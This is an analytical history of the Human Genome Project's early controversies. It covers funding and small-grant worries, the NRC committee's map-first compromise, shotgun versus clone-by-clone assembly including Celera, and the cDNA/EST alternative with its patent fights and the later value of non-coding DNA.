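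Cook-Deegan tested the claim on the National Institute of General Medical Sciences, the part of the NIH that funded basic genetics and had first housed the genome program. Its investigator-initiated genetics grants fell from $187.8 million in 1989 to $159 million in 1990, while the NIH's genome budget rose by about as much, from $28.2 million to $59.5 million. The genetics grants recovered from 1991 onward. To estimate the lasting effect, he asked what would have happened if the genetics program had grown at the same rate as the rest of the NIH from 1987 to 1992.

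| NIH spending in 1992 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Basic genetics program, if it had kept pace with the NIH | 255 |
| Basic genetics program, actual | 229.5 |
| Genome center, actual | 104.9 |
| Genetics and genome together, actual | 334.4 |

By these figures, about $25 million of the genome center's budget came out of basic genetics, and about $80 million was money the NIH would not otherwise have had. Both sides were therefore partly right, though Jordan was closer to the truth than Mathews.

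The estimate assumes that Congress would not have given the $80 million to the NIH for anything else, which is doubtful. At a hearing on the 1991 budget, Representative David Obey asked whether putting $100 million into individual grants would do any great long-term damage. The House then cut the genome request, largely to protect such grants, and the project received just under $90 million of the $108 million requested. At least some legislators thus saw the two kinds of research as competing for the same money.

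Cook-Deegan's figures also stop in 1992, before large-scale human sequencing began. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, which makes it less likely that the project crowded out small grants in its most expensive years. The evidence from the early years supports a narrower complaint than the letter writers made. Basic geneticists had less money for several years than they would have had without the project, but there is little sign that other biologists did.

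### Technicians or scientists

A graduate student learns to do research by working on an open question, and many of the letter writers thought that sequencing offered none. Rechsteiner predicted "armies of technicians skilled only in obtaining DNA sequences". Kathleen Beckingham of Rice University called it "expensive, tedious, boring, useless work" and warned that it would ruin any young scientists it attracted. Mary Sue Coleman, a biochemist at the University of Kentucky, had read of students refusing such projects because the results would not advance their careers. A technician wrote from the Scripps Clinic in California that technicians liked to learn too, and that sequencing would teach them only one skill.

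The description fitted the methods of the time. The planners at Santa Cruz in 1985 had thought that sequencing 50,000 letters of DNA a week might be feasible by 1988. But in 1990 Bart Barrell, who had managed some of the largest sequencing projects in the world, estimated that most laboratories averaged no more than 50,000 letters a year.

Leroy Hood accepted that the work was dull but saw this as a reason to support the project. In *No*, his side of a debate with Davis in The Scientist, he pointed out that molecular biologists already spent much of their time on repetitive manual labor. He argued that the project would develop machines to do this labor and train biologists who understood computing and engineering. Hood built sequencing machines, so he had a stake in this, but he also knew better than most critics what machines could do.

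Hood was closer to the truth about who would join. Utz lists computer engineers, mathematicians, statisticians and lawyers among those who worked on the project. By 1996 Tilghman could dismiss the old worry about finding willing workers with "Short of people we're not". Jim Kent wrote the software that assembled the first draft of the human sequence. Someone who spent those years running sequencing machines may not have received a good scientific education, but the critics were wrong to assume that the project would consist almost entirely of such work.

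### From a gene to a cure

Supporters promised Congress medical benefits, and several critics replied that finding a disease gene is a long way from treating the disease. John Byers, a zoologist at the University of Idaho, wrote to one of his senators that biologists had known the location and sequence of the sickle-cell gene for more than 20 years, and there was still no cure.

His dates were wrong, because practical sequencing methods did not appear until 1977, but his example was better than he thought. Sickle-cell disease deforms red blood cells. Cook-Deegan recounts that Vernon Ingram traced it in the 1950s to a change in a single building block of hemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen. By 1990 biologists had known the exact molecular fault for more than 30 years, but regulators did not approve the first gene-editing treatment until 2023.

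Roger Davis of the University of Colorado added that few diseases come from a defect in one gene. Researchers who found the right stretch of DNA would still have to work out the biochemistry and physiology linking it to the disease. He preferred to study diseases one step at a time rather than take a "risky 'leap-frog' approach".

Rechsteiner made a related argument from recent successes. Michael Brown and Joseph Goldstein did not know where the relevant genes were when they explained how the body handles cholesterol. Geneticists had found the genes for cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy using maps and targeted searches, without long stretches of sequence. Rechsteiner therefore supported better maps, as did several other letter writers, but thought the rest of the project unnecessary.

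These examples show that biologists could find disease genes without a complete sequence, but not that they were doing so efficiently. The Huntington's gene, for example, was still missing. Cook-Deegan thought the best argument for the project was that it would make finding genes faster and cheaper, because this had become a bottleneck in many areas of medical research. The sickle-cell example does not refute that argument. But faster gene discovery would not guarantee cures, so anyone who had told Congress to expect them still had to answer Byers.

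### Politics and central direction

Davis objected in *Yes* that the project came from an administrator who wanted to bring centrally managed "big science" to biology, not from molecular geneticists with a pressing need for it. It then won political support because a complete sequence was as definite and visible a goal as putting a man on the moon. Davis worried that this appeal would let one field escape comparison with others. He and his colleagues explained this concern more fully in the letter to *Science*, where they saw no "obvious justification for insulation from competition with other kinds of research".

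Others feared for the NIH as a whole. David Brown, dean of the University of Minnesota's medical school, warned Raub that yielding to outside pressure would lead to the "further politicization of the NIH" and perhaps to its dismantling. Janet Stavnezer, at the University of Massachusetts, thought that scientists who got themselves named a research center found money easily, even if their science was not very good. Rechsteiner compared the decision to include yeast, worms and plants to the way defense contractors spread their factories over many states. An assistant professor at Oregon State went much further and invoked Trofim Lysenko, whose unsound ideas the Soviet state had imposed on biology, but conceded that the genome project was less damaging. The comparison was poor because Lysenko had used state power to suppress genetics, while most NIH money still went to scientists who chose their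 own problems.

Jordan answered the charge of big science by pointing to Bruce Alberts, whose 1985 editorial defending small laboratories against large ones Rechsteiner had cited in his letter. Alberts had since chaired the National Research Council committee that designed the project, and strongly supported it. Cook-Deegan adds that genome grants went through the NIH's normal peer review. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the project would fund bad proposals, but it does not answer Davis's complaint, because peer reviewers chose among genome proposals only after Congress had decided how much genome research to fund.

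A Senate hearing on July 11, 1990 gave Davis some support. Mervis, in *On Capitol Hill*, describes it as a routine occasion that turned explosive when Senator Pete Domenici, the project's patron, attacked Davis, who had asked for a review of its funding. Domenici told him that the program was "exciting enough to keep somebody like myself energized" while Congress tried to reduce the deficit. Issues in Science and Technology states that Rechsteiner also testified, but Cook-Deegan, who was present, recalls that the hearing had been moved earlier and that Rechsteiner walked in just after it ended.

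That summer both sides lobbied. Watson spent days on the telephone urging leading molecular biologists to write to the House committee that controlled the budget. The critics had mostly written to the NIH, the White House and senators outside the appropriations subcommittees. The subcommittee that cut the genome budget had its own reasons, and its staff learned of the letter campaigns only when Watson and a reporter mentioned them. Davis was right that a project with its own budget and goal would depend on politicians, but in 1990 that dependence cost the project money as well as protecting it.

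### Critics who changed their minds

The anger faded quickly. At a genome meeting in San Diego in October 1990, Davis said that he had not been "converted" but that there was "much less disagreement". Cook-Deegan explains that critics had begun to notice how much the plan had changed. For several years it would concentrate on maps and better technology, which most of them wanted anyway. Watson would not let them treat this as a victory over sequencing. He told the meeting that supporting that work without sequencing was "like saying I'll marry you but there will be no sex". Donald Brown of the Carnegie Institution remained opposed, and he and Watson ended up shouting at each other.

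Some skeptics had changed their minds before then. David Botstein, who had drawn applause for attacking the sequencing plan in 1986, and David Baltimore both later helped build support for the project. *Issues in Science and Technology* credits them with recognizing its value "quickly", but Baltimore was still expressing caution in a speech in February 1988, according to The Scientist's *NAS Report*.

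Stavnezer changed her mind more completely. In 1990 she told Raub that she knew no scientist who thought the project a good idea. Decades later she told Utz that it had been "a most important and wonderful project". Hers is only one reply, and it went to the institute that ran the project, so the other letter writers may not have come to agree. But Tilghman described a "sea-change" in biologists' opinion as early as 1996. She attributed it partly to self-interest, joking that a genome enthusiast was a critic who had just found a match in the database and no longer had to sequence the gene.

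Weinberg's position is harder to classify. He later wrote an essay on genetics for *Science* with Eric Lander, who had organized a genome center at Weinberg's institute. But in 2010 Weinberg again argued that biologists should start with hypotheses.

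## A complete map first, the sequence later

The plan that calmed many of the critics in 1990 was already in the National Research Council's report of February 1988. The council's 15-member committee included supporters such as James Watson and Leroy Hood and skeptics such as David Botstein. Many members knew little about mapping and sequencing when they started, and they spent much of their time questioning specialists.

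The committee considered three options. The government could start sequencing at once in one or a few large centers, let the sequence accumulate through ordinary grants, or first pay for better methods and test them on a modest scale. The committee expected ordinary grants to take more than 20 years to produce a complete sequence, if they ever did. It thought existing methods were too slow and expensive for an immediate start, so it chose to improve the methods first.

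### The terms of the compromise

The committee wanted mapping to begin immediately. The best linkage map of the time had markers about 10 million letters apart on average. The committee wanted a marker every million letters, which it thought would take several years and about $40 million. It also hoped for a complete ordered collection of DNA fragments within ten years. Large-scale sequencing would wait until it became much cheaper. Meanwhile, pilot projects would each try to read about 1 million letters in a row, 5 to 10 times the longest stretch read so far, partly to find out what went wrong at that scale. The committee did not want a strict order of work, and it advised against a central plan to finish the physical map before the pilots began.

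Grants were to go only to work that might improve the scale or efficiency of mapping or sequencing 5- to 10-fold. A laboratory that wanted to isolate one interesting gene by standard methods would have to apply elsewhere. The committee asked for $200 million a year for 15 years, about 3 percent of federal spending on biological research, and insisted that none of it come from existing grants. In the early years, about $120 million of the annual budget would pay for 1,200 people, $55 million for buildings and equipment, and $25 million for shared services such as a store of DNA fragments and a data center.

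The committee also recommended against building one or a few large sequencing centers "at present". It preferred university centers of 30 to 100 people, in which 3 to 10 research groups would share equipment, alongside ordinary small laboratories. Small laboratories had produced nearly all the important new methods in biology. Funders could also compare several competing centers and move money to the approach that worked best.

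These terms addressed most of the complaints about small grants, peer review and premature sequencing. But the committee still wanted the whole genome sequenced eventually, and it had to explain why.

### Why complete

A laboratory hunting for one gene has to sort through fragments from the whole genome and throw nearly all of them away. The next laboratory, looking for a different gene, starts again. The committee compared this to finding a needle in a haystack over and over. Researchers who put all the fragments in order keep every one, because each fills a place in the map. The committee expected the ordered collection to "quickly pay for itself" by sparing laboratories their separate searches. The savings would depend on how many searches there would be, and biologists knew of more than 3,000 inherited disorders but had found the responsible gene for fewer than 3 percent of them.

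This is a good argument for an ordered collection of fragments but a weaker one for the full sequence, because a laboratory could take the fragment it needed from the collection and sequence only that.

The committee's case for the sequence itself was that a catalogue of genes is useful before anyone knows what most of them do. It gave the example of a biologist studying cyclic nucleotides, small molecules that carry signals inside cells. The biologist could search the catalogue for every gene that resembles known genes for proteins that bind these molecules, make an antibody against the protein each gene encodes, and test which proteins take part in a particular signal. This method works only if somebody already understands a related gene. It also works much better with a complete catalogue, since a search of a partial one may miss the gene that matters. The committee added that unforeseen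 uses would turn up, and that once sequencing was cheap, sequencing everything would be easier than picking out the expressed genes first.

The committee also thought it wasteful for every laboratory to equip itself to read the 100,000 to 1 million letters that interested it. In the committee's view, determining a sequence, as opposed to analyzing it, was ideally "an exercise of production, not of research". Critics who found sequencing tedious had said much the same, and the committee used their point to argue for moving the work out of small laboratories.

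The committee advised against sequencing in a few large factories because the technology was still in its infancy, even though factories would seem the natural place for it if sequencing is production. For the time being, it wanted to support groups that were good at inventing methods, not "routine production centers staffed mainly by technicians".

### Putting the pieces together

According to *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, a review of genome assembly, no sequencing machine could read a chromosome from end to end, and none can today. Researchers instead use shotgun sequencing, which Frederick Sanger and others developed around 1980. They break many copies of a DNA molecule at random, read a few hundred letters from each fragment, and use a computer to join these "reads" where their letters overlap.

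The committee did not think this would work on the whole human genome at once. It expected short random reads to leave millions of gaps, and a stretch of a few hundred letters is of little use when most genes are many thousands of letters long. The human genome also contains many repeats, which are nearly identical sequences found in many places, so two reads that seem to overlap may come from different chromosomes. The committee considered it impossible to organize the sequencing without precise maps of the regions to be read.

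With a map, researchers could work clone by clone. A clone is one of the large fragments grown in microbes. Phil Green of the University of Washington described the HGP's version of this method in *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun* (1997). Researchers started with mapped markers about 100,000 letters apart and used them to find overlapping clones, most 130,000 letters or longer. They cut each clone with enzymes to check its size and overlaps, then shotgun sequenced the chosen clones one at a time. They then "finished" each clone with extra reads to close gaps and settle doubtful letters. A sequence that occurs thousands of times in the genome may occur only once or twice in a single clone, so the computer has far fewer chances to join the wrong reads.

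### How many gaps random reading leaves

Eric Lander and the mathematician Michael Waterman published the standard way to estimate the gaps in 1988. Suppose a genome has G letters and researchers take N reads of L letters each, starting at random places. The coverage, c, is NL/G, the average number of times they read each letter. One read misses a given letter with probability 1 − L/G, so all N reads miss it with probability (1 − L/G)ᴺ. When N is large, this is almost exactly e⁻ᶜ, where e is about 2.718. A gap follows a read if no other read starts within that read's length. This also has a probability of about e⁻ᶜ, so the expected number of gaps is about Ne⁻ᶜ.

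Researchers need 60 million reads of 500 letters each to cover 3 billion letters tenfold. They miss a fraction e⁻¹⁰ of the letters, or about 0.0000454, which comes to about 136,000 letters in about 2,700 gaps averaging 50 letters each.

| Coverage | Reads | Letters missed | Gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 1.1 billion | 2.2 million |
| 3 | 18 million | 149 million | 896,000 |
| 5 | 30 million | 20 million | 202,000 |
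| 10 | 60 million | 136,000 | 2,700 |

Raising the coverage from 5 to 10 doubles the cost of reading but removes almost 99 percent of the gaps. By this estimate, a random approach looks quite practical.

Real sequencing leaves more breaks than this. An overlap of two or three letters is too short to show reliably that two reads belong together. If the computer requires an overlap of 35 letters, the last 35 letters of each read no longer help to connect it to the next, and the expected number of breaks at tenfold coverage rises to about 5,500. Some stretches of human DNA also grow poorly in bacteria, so the reads are unevenly spread.

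Repeats cause a different problem. If the same 5,000 letters occur in two places, a 500-letter read from the middle matches both, and the computer cannot determine which sequence should come next. Extra coverage does not solve this, because no letters are missing.

### Weber and Myers against Green

In 1997 the geneticist James Weber and the computer scientist Gene Myers proposed to skip the ordered clones and shotgun the whole genome. To get past repeats, they planned to read both ends of fragments of known approximate length. If a 10,000-letter fragment has a 5,000-letter repeat in the middle, its ends lie in the distinct sequences on either side, so the pair of end reads links those sequences across the repeat. An unbroken stretch of assembled sequence is called a contig, and a series of contigs linked by such pairs is a scaffold.

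In *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997), Weber and Myers simulated sequencing a genome that was one-quarter repeats, using 400-letter reads at tenfold coverage. They found about 16,000 gaps, which averaged 70 letters and made up 0.04 percent of the genome. They placed the reads at random and assumed, without assembling any sequence, that a computer would correctly join any reads that overlapped outside a repeat.

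Green thought that real DNA would be much harder. Some duplicated regions run to tens or hundreds of thousands of letters, and the copies can be more than 99.9 percent identical, so the paired reads would often fail to span them. The HGP also wanted reads from both strands to check for errors. Tenfold coverage gives each strand only fivefold coverage, which leaves about 200,000 gaps on each, according to the table. Green estimated that closing them would take about 450,000 more sequencing reactions, even if every one worked. Worst of all, a laboratory that finishes one clone at a time learns quickly when something is wrong, but problems with the shotgun method might not appear until the money was spent.

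They also disagreed about cost. Weber and Myers put clone-by-clone sequencing at 30 cents per finished letter, or about $900 million. Their own method would need 30 billion raw letters at a cent each, plus $90 million for computing, though they left out the cost of closing gaps. Green replied that mapping and preparing clones accounted for less than 10 percent of the cost of clone-by-clone sequencing, so skipping them would save little. Random reading accounted for 60 to 70 percent. Raising the coverage from 7-fold to 10-fold would multiply that part by 10/7, turning 70 percent into 100, so the shotgun's reads alone could cost as much as the entire clone-by-clone project.

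Green's proportions also cast doubt on the 30-cent figure. At a cent per raw letter, sevenfold coverage costs 7 cents, and if that is 60 to 70 percent of the total, a finished letter costs 10 to 12 cents. Much of the saving Weber and Myers calculated therefore came from the prices they assumed for the two methods.

Weber and Myers had a better argument about time. Most laboratories wanted particular genes soon, so the two proposed producing most of the sequence quickly and leaving the difficult regions "for future years". They estimated that the sequence would save $350 million a year if it made American biomedical research even 1 percent more efficient. Green doubted that unmapped reads would be much use in the meantime, and the HGP continued to sequence clone by clone.

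### Celera

In May 1998 Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist, announced a company that would sequence the human genome within three years for $300 million. The company, soon named Celera Genomics, planned to use the whole-genome shotgun. *Managing “Big Science”* (Lambright 2002), a case study of how the government ran the HGP, reports that virtually everyone took this as a direct challenge to the public project. Venter and his colleagues had sequenced a bacterium by the same method in 1995. According to *The Bermuda Triangle*, a history of data sharing in the HGP, they now also had machines that separated DNA in thin tubes instead of slabs of gel and could run around the clock.

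Venter predicted that tenfold coverage would leave fewer than 5,000 contigs. Maynard Olson, who had served on the NRC committee, predicted more than 100,000 separate components, too many to place on the chromosomes. Their forecasts were never properly tested, because Celera stopped at about fivefold coverage and added the HGP's data, which were free on the web. Its whole-genome assembly of the combined data had 221,036 contigs in 118,968 scaffolds. This result was much closer to Olson's figure, though Celera had made only half the reads Venter's prediction assumed. For a second assembly, Celera first sorted its reads according to the HGP's clones. This assembly had only 3,845 components, and Celera used it for the biological analyses it published in 2001.

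Three leaders of the public project, Waterston, Lander and Sulston, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002) that Celera had not shown that the shotgun method worked. They noted that Celera had cut the HGP's sequence into 550-letter pieces, each overlapping the next by half. When they cut the finished sequence of chromosome 22 the same way and ran the pieces through an assembly program, half of the reassembled sequence lay in contigs of at least 421,000 letters, compared with 11,000 for random reads at fivefold coverage. In their view, Celera's evenly spaced pieces had preserved the HGP's own assembly.

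Celera's scientists answered that chromosome 22 was an unfairly easy case, because it was finished and made up only about 1 percent of the genome. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002), Myers, Sutton and colleagues cut up all the HGP data, most of it rough draft, and allowed for errors in the overlaps. The resulting contigs were short, with half of the sequence in contigs of 6,800 letters or more. They credited Celera's 27 million paired reads with establishing the order of the pieces over long distances. Neither experiment shows what Celera could have done alone, but both are informative, because evenly cut pieces would preserve much of the HGP's assembly where its sequence was finished and much less where it was rough.

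Later work gave a better answer. In 2001 Celera assembled the mouse genome from its own reads. It then reassembled the human genome without the HGP's assembled sequence, using its own reads and short sequences from the ends of large clones (Istrail and colleagues, *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison*, 2004). The public mouse project also adopted the shotgun method, and Powledge reported in *Shotgun sequencing comes of age* that the project's draft was better than the first draft of the human genome. Green had been too pessimistic about the method producing a good draft of a mammal's genome. His doubts about finishing one are harder to dismiss, because the HGP finished the human sequence from clones.

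The NRC committee had also been too sure that nobody could organize the sequencing without a detailed map. Still, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which was meant to avoid mapping clones, benefited from the decision to map first. Weber and Myers had counted on more than 30,000 mapped markers to guide their assembly, and Celera used the HGP's maps to place its scaffolds on the chromosomes.

### What became of the recommendations

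The HGP followed much of the plan. It made maps before sequencing on a large scale, tested its methods in pilot projects and on smaller genomes, and by Cook-Deegan's estimate ran mostly on new money. The American share of the cost was about $3 billion, the same total as $200 million a year for 15 years, although the annual budget started far below $200 million. Congress ignored the majority's advice to put one agency in charge, but the NIH became the leader in practice.

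Sequencing costs fell more slowly than the committee had planned. It had divided the project into three five-year periods and hoped to get five times as much done per dollar in each period as in the one before, a 25-fold gain by the third. In 1997 Weber and Myers still thought 30 cents per finished letter was optimistic, and that was only about three to seven times cheaper than the 1987 cost of $1 to $2.

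The HGP also required greater accuracy than the committee did. The committee would have accepted one error in 1,000 letters in the first version, partly because it believed a person's two copies of a chromosome differ at about one letter in 100. By 1997, geneticists estimated human variation at about one letter in 1,000. Errors at the committee's rate would have been as common as the real differences researchers wanted to find, so the HGP set its limit at one error in 10,000 letters.

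The HGP did not keep to the advice against large centers. After Celera's announcement, Watson's successor, Francis Collins, turned the HGP into what Lambright calls a crash program and added the interim goal of a draft covering 90 percent of the genome. Sixteen major centers were sequencing human DNA in 2001, and five of them were expected to do 85 percent of the work by the end of the project.

The committee had left room for this. It had objected to large centers only "at present", expected production units to take over as the methods matured, and wanted a scientific board to advise on when to set up large sequencing efforts. The protection for small laboratories, which had led some biologists to accept the compromise, was therefore temporary. In exchange, those laboratories could use the results almost at once, because every center had to put new sequence into the public GenBank database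 within 24 hours.

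## Expressed genes only, or the whole genome

The National Research Council committee put off sequencing all 3 billion letters but kept it as the goal. Some biologists wanted to sequence much less. The committee estimated that the parts of the genome that code for protein came to about 100 million letters. At $1 to $2 a letter, reading them once would cost $100 million to $200 million, no more than the committee wanted to spend in a single year. Robert Weinberg had proposed sequencing these parts using cDNA, the DNA copies of expressed genes. Sydney Brenner in Britain and Craig Venter at the NIH later tried this.

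### The argument from junk

Many of the letters that reached the NIH in 1990 relied on the point that about 95 percent of human DNA does not code for protein. Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel laureate at Johns Hopkins University, called this DNA "filler" and wanted to start with regions related to disease. Janet Stavnezer, whose letter Utz reproduces, called it "junk as far as we can tell". She was right to qualify the claim, since nobody had shown that this DNA had no function.

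Joseph Gall of the Carnegie Institution had better evidence. According to *Early Skirmishes*, he pointed out that roundworms and fruit flies have only 3 to 6 percent as much DNA as people, while salamanders and many plants have ten times as much as people. Salamanders presumably don't need ten times as many instructions, so an animal can carry a great deal of idle DNA. Gall suggested making physical maps, sequencing genes of interest, and perhaps cataloguing all the coding DNA. But his comparison could not show which stretches of human DNA were idle.

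Even Walter Gilbert accepted part of the argument. At Cold Spring Harbor in 1986, he proposed to sequence the 1 percent of the genome with a known function first, then the next 10 percent, and then the rest, including the junk DNA. Each stage would get equal resources, so Gilbert counted on sequencing becoming about ten times cheaper from one stage to the next.

Brenner, a molecular biologist who had served on the National Research Council committee, was in no hurry to read the junk DNA. In *Differences between human and fish DNA*, an interview recorded in 1994, he distinguished junk, which people keep, from garbage, which they throw out. Useless DNA must be junk, he said, because garbage would no longer be there. When people at his lectures asked how he knew the junk contained nothing important, he told them he wasn't worried, "because I believe in leaving problems to the next generation".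 In an interview with Discover about ten years later, he compared sequencing the genome to income tax, which people may not evade but can find "legal means of avoiding".

His argument for sequencing the genes first held as long as they were worth more per dollar than the junk, even if some of the junk was useful.

### Copying the genes

To make cDNA, researchers extract RNA from a tissue such as brain. Most mature messenger RNAs end in a long run of the letter A, so a short string of Ts will stick to them. Starting from this string, an enzyme called reverse transcriptase builds a DNA strand that matches the RNA. Researchers then make the second strand, insert each copy into a bacterium, and grow the bacteria into colonies, which together form a cDNA library. The library contains the genes that were active in that tissue, without their introns, and almost none of the DNA between genes.

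Brenner, in *Human Genome project generates new funds for science*, recalled that he began hiring people for this work in 1986 with a research award of about £300,000. He wanted to sequence cDNAs and then find their places on the chromosomes. He thought the long debates about physical and linkage maps were beside the point, because biologists needed only one map: "give us the genes and tell us where they are". In 1989 the British government agreed to provide £11 million over three years. *Early Skirmishes*, by Cook-Deegan, gives physical mapping a larger part in Brenner's original proposal and describes the British program as turning more strongly to coding regions after its first year. In both accounts, the British started with the genes. The 1991 news story *Gambling on a shortcut to genome sequencing* summed up the American position as being that the entire sequence was essential.

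### Venter's tags

Venter made the cDNA route much faster by reading only part of each copy. His group picked colonies at random from a library and read a few hundred letters from each, enough to tell one gene from another. He called these short readings expressed sequence tags, or ESTs. With the new automated sequencers, he could produce almost 100 a day.

Venter, Mark Adams and their colleagues reported on more than 600 human brain cDNAs in *Complementary DNA sequencing* (1991). They had found 337 new genes, 48 of which resembled genes from other organisms, including several from the fruit fly. They expected that researchers could tag most human genes within a few years at a fraction of the cost of sequencing the genome. The next year, in *Sequence identification of 2,375 human brain genes*, Adams, Dubnick and colleagues brought the total to more than 2,500 new genes, roughly doubling the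 number of human genes known from their sequence. They thought these might be as many as 5 percent of all human genes. They had read 870,769 letters of DNA, equal in length to 0.03 percent of the genome.

Adams, Kerlavage and colleagues reported in *3,400 new expressed sequence tags identify diversity of transcripts in human brain* that by 1993 the tags represented about 6,000 genes active in the brain. About half of the tags that seemed to include protein-coding sequence matched nothing in the public databases. Venter's group had evidence that these genes existed and some idea of where they were active, but often had no evidence of what they did.

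### Who could own a tag

This ignorance became a legal problem when Venter applied for patents. Sturdy (2025), in *The commercial roots of the genomic commons*, recounts that the head of the NIH's technology transfer office persuaded him to apply because the law required the agency to promote commercial use of its research. The applications, filed in June 1991 and February 1992, covered 337 and 2,375 tags. They also claimed the complete genes, although most of their sequence was still unknown.

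James Watson said that "virtually any monkey" could do such work. He feared that the patents would undermine the value of the HGP. Bernadine Healy, the NIH director and Watson's superior, defended the patents as a way to turn gene discoveries into public benefits. Their quarrel hastened Watson's resignation in April 1992, though he had already said his time in the job was nearing its end. The biologist Hamilton Smith, who later worked with Venter, told Gitschier in *A Half-Century of Inspiration* that he asked Venter where his horns were when the two first met in 1993.

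The patent office rejected the first applications in 1992, as *The Bermuda Triangle* notes, and Healy's successor, Harold Varmus, dropped them in early 1994. By then private companies were filing on a far larger scale. Human Genome Sciences, which had the rights to patents from Venter's new institute, had applied for patents on 9,900 sequences, and Incyte said it had applied for 40,000 more. The drug company Merck responded by paying university researchers to produce tags and publish them, starting with $10 million in 1994. Sturdy argues that Merck did this to protect itself, because large drug companies did not want to buy licenses from small ones at every step.

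The patent office wavered for several years and granted Incyte a patent on tags in 1998. It tightened its rules in 2001, and in 2005 a federal appeals court confirmed that a tag cannot be patented if nobody knows what the gene does. The court did not decide whether tags were worth collecting. Merck paid for public tags, so it very likely thought they were useful for research.

### Why rare messages go missing

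A cell makes very different amounts of RNA from different genes. *A new set of ESTs and cDNA clones*, a study of citrus plants, explains that 10 to 20 genes usually account for at least a fifth of a cell's messenger RNA, with several thousand copies each, while several thousand other genes have fewer than 10 copies each. Anyone who picks cDNAs at random will therefore sequence the common ones repeatedly.

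The formula for the letters that shotgun reads miss also gives the size of this problem. If a message makes up a fraction p of the RNA, the probability that N random reads all miss it is about e⁻ᴺᵖ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the message at least once, that probability must be 0.05, so Np must be about 3. A message that makes up 1/500,000 of the RNA therefore requires about 3 × 500,000, or 1.5 million, reads.

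| Share of the RNA | Reads for a 95 percent chance | Time at 100 reads a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million | 41 years |

By the time the rarest of these messages is likely to have appeared once, the most common will have appeared about 15,000 times. At 500 letters a read, 1.5 million reads is a quarter of the number needed to cover the whole genome once. Repeating this for ten tissues would take enough reads to cover the genome two and a half times.

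Highly expressed genes are not overrepresented in genomic DNA, because a gene that makes one mRNA molecule per cell takes up as much of the genome as an equally long gene that makes thousands.

Researchers can reduce the bias by "normalizing" a library. They separate the two strands of every cDNA and let the strands pair up again. Common sequences pair up quickly, so the strands still single after a while include a larger share of rare sequences, and researchers keep those. The National Research Council committee knew about the problem in 1988 and listed normalized libraries among the techniques it wanted to develop. But no treatment of a brain library will recover a gene that is active only in the testis, or only for a few days in the embryo.

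Some genes were missed for a long time. *Identification of novel human transcripts* (2004) describes 27 human transcripts that were still missing from existing catalogues more than a decade after the first expressed sequence tags. The researchers found them by making a high-quality cDNA library from testis and by comparing mouse transcripts with the human genome sequence. Some of the transcripts they studied appeared to be expressed at low levels.

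### Was it cheaper to read everything?

The National Research Council committee had two replies to the cDNA proposal, the first about cost. The committee expected most human sequencing in the near future to use cDNA. But it thought that once sequencing became cheap, sorting out the genes and setting aside repeated copies of the same cDNA would take more work than sequencing the whole genome and using computer programs to find the genes.

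For most genes, this reply was wrong throughout the HGP. Even at 10 cents a letter, a low estimate for 1997, sequencing the genome would cost $300 million, while sequencing 100 million letters of code would cost only $10 million. Tags were cheaper still. The reply was much stronger for the rarest genes, because searching for them could cost nearly as much as reading the whole genome. Biologists who wanted most of the genes soon should have chosen cDNA, but the need to find the rest was a good reason to want the genome as well.

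The committee also overestimated the computer programs, which had trouble finding human genes, as the long dispute over the number of genes showed. Tags helped greatly, because a tag that matches a stretch of the genome shows that the cell copies that stretch into RNA. The two approaches therefore worked better together than either side had suggested.

### What lay outside the genes

The committee's second reply was that the whole sequence would reveal important regions that nobody suspected. As an example, it cited researchers who had compared 3,500 letters of DNA that regulate the gene *engrailed* in two fruit fly species. They found more than 50 short blocks that had stayed the same during evolution, and suspected that most were sites where proteins attach to control the gene. A cDNA library would not normally contain such sequences, because the cell does not include them in its finished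 messenger RNA.

This prediction came true. The critics were right that little of the genome codes for protein, and the actual figure, 2 percent or less, is even lower than their estimate. But when researchers compared the human and mouse genomes in 2002, they estimated that natural selection had preserved about 5 percent of the human sequence, which means more functional DNA lies outside the protein-coding sequence than within it. Later estimates are higher, though most are far below the 80 percent for which the ENCODE consortium claimed a biochemical function in 2012.

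Brenner unintentionally contributed to this result. He had turned to the puffer fish, which has about an eighth as much DNA as humans, to avoid the junk. In 2005 biologists compared the fish's genome with the human one and found nearly 1,400 stretches of non-coding DNA that had hardly changed since the two lineages separated more than 400 million years ago. When they tested 25 of these stretches in zebrafish embryos, 23 switched genes on.

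Non-coding DNA matters in medicine too. About nine in ten of the variants that genome-wide association studies have linked to common diseases and other traits lie outside coding DNA. However, a linked variant often only lies near the one that affects the trait, and coding DNA contains several times as many of the linked variants as its small share of the genome would predict. Still, researchers who had sequenced only the genes would have missed most of these associations.

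The gene-editing treatment for sickle-cell disease, for example, targets noncoding DNA. It leaves the disease-causing mutation, which is in coding DNA, unchanged and disables a switch inside an intron of another gene, *BCL11A*. This gene normally shuts down the fetal form of hemoglobin after birth. With the switch disabled, the patient's red blood cells make fetal hemoglobin again, which the sickle-cell mutation does not affect. Cells cut this intron out of the messenger RNA, so a cDNA catalogue would have included *BCL11A* without its switch.

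### The return of the selective approach

Around 2009, geneticists went back to sequencing only the coding part of the genome, now called the exome. They break up a patient's DNA and add short probes that match the known exons. The matching fragments stick to the probes. The researchers then wash away the rest and sequence what remains, about 1 to 2 percent of the genome.

Exome sequencing worked very well for rare disorders caused by a single gene. In 2010 a group at the University of Washington found the gene for Miller syndrome, which causes malformations of the face and limbs, by sequencing the exomes of four patients from three families and looking for a gene damaged in all of them. Doctors soon used the method for diagnosis. In 2013 a group at Baylor College of Medicine reported identifying the cause of illness in 62 of its first 250 patients. Exome sequencing could not show how many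 of the 188 undiagnosed patients had a fault outside the exons.

Weinberg and Brenner could reasonably cite exome sequencing as support for their view. Sequencing a whole genome still cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2010, and most of the known causes of single-gene disorders were in the small part of the genome they had wanted to read first. Exome sequencing also avoids the bias of cDNA toward highly expressed genes, because it starts from DNA, where a gene is equally represented whether its RNA transcripts are rare or common.

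Selecting exons before sequencing became easy partly because the whole genome had already been sequenced. Geneticists needed a list of exons to design the probes and a reference sequence to place the fragments they captured. A large cDNA catalogue could have supplied much of the list, but it would have missed some of the most rarely expressed genes. It also would not have shown where one exon ends and the next begins, because the exons in cDNA are already joined.

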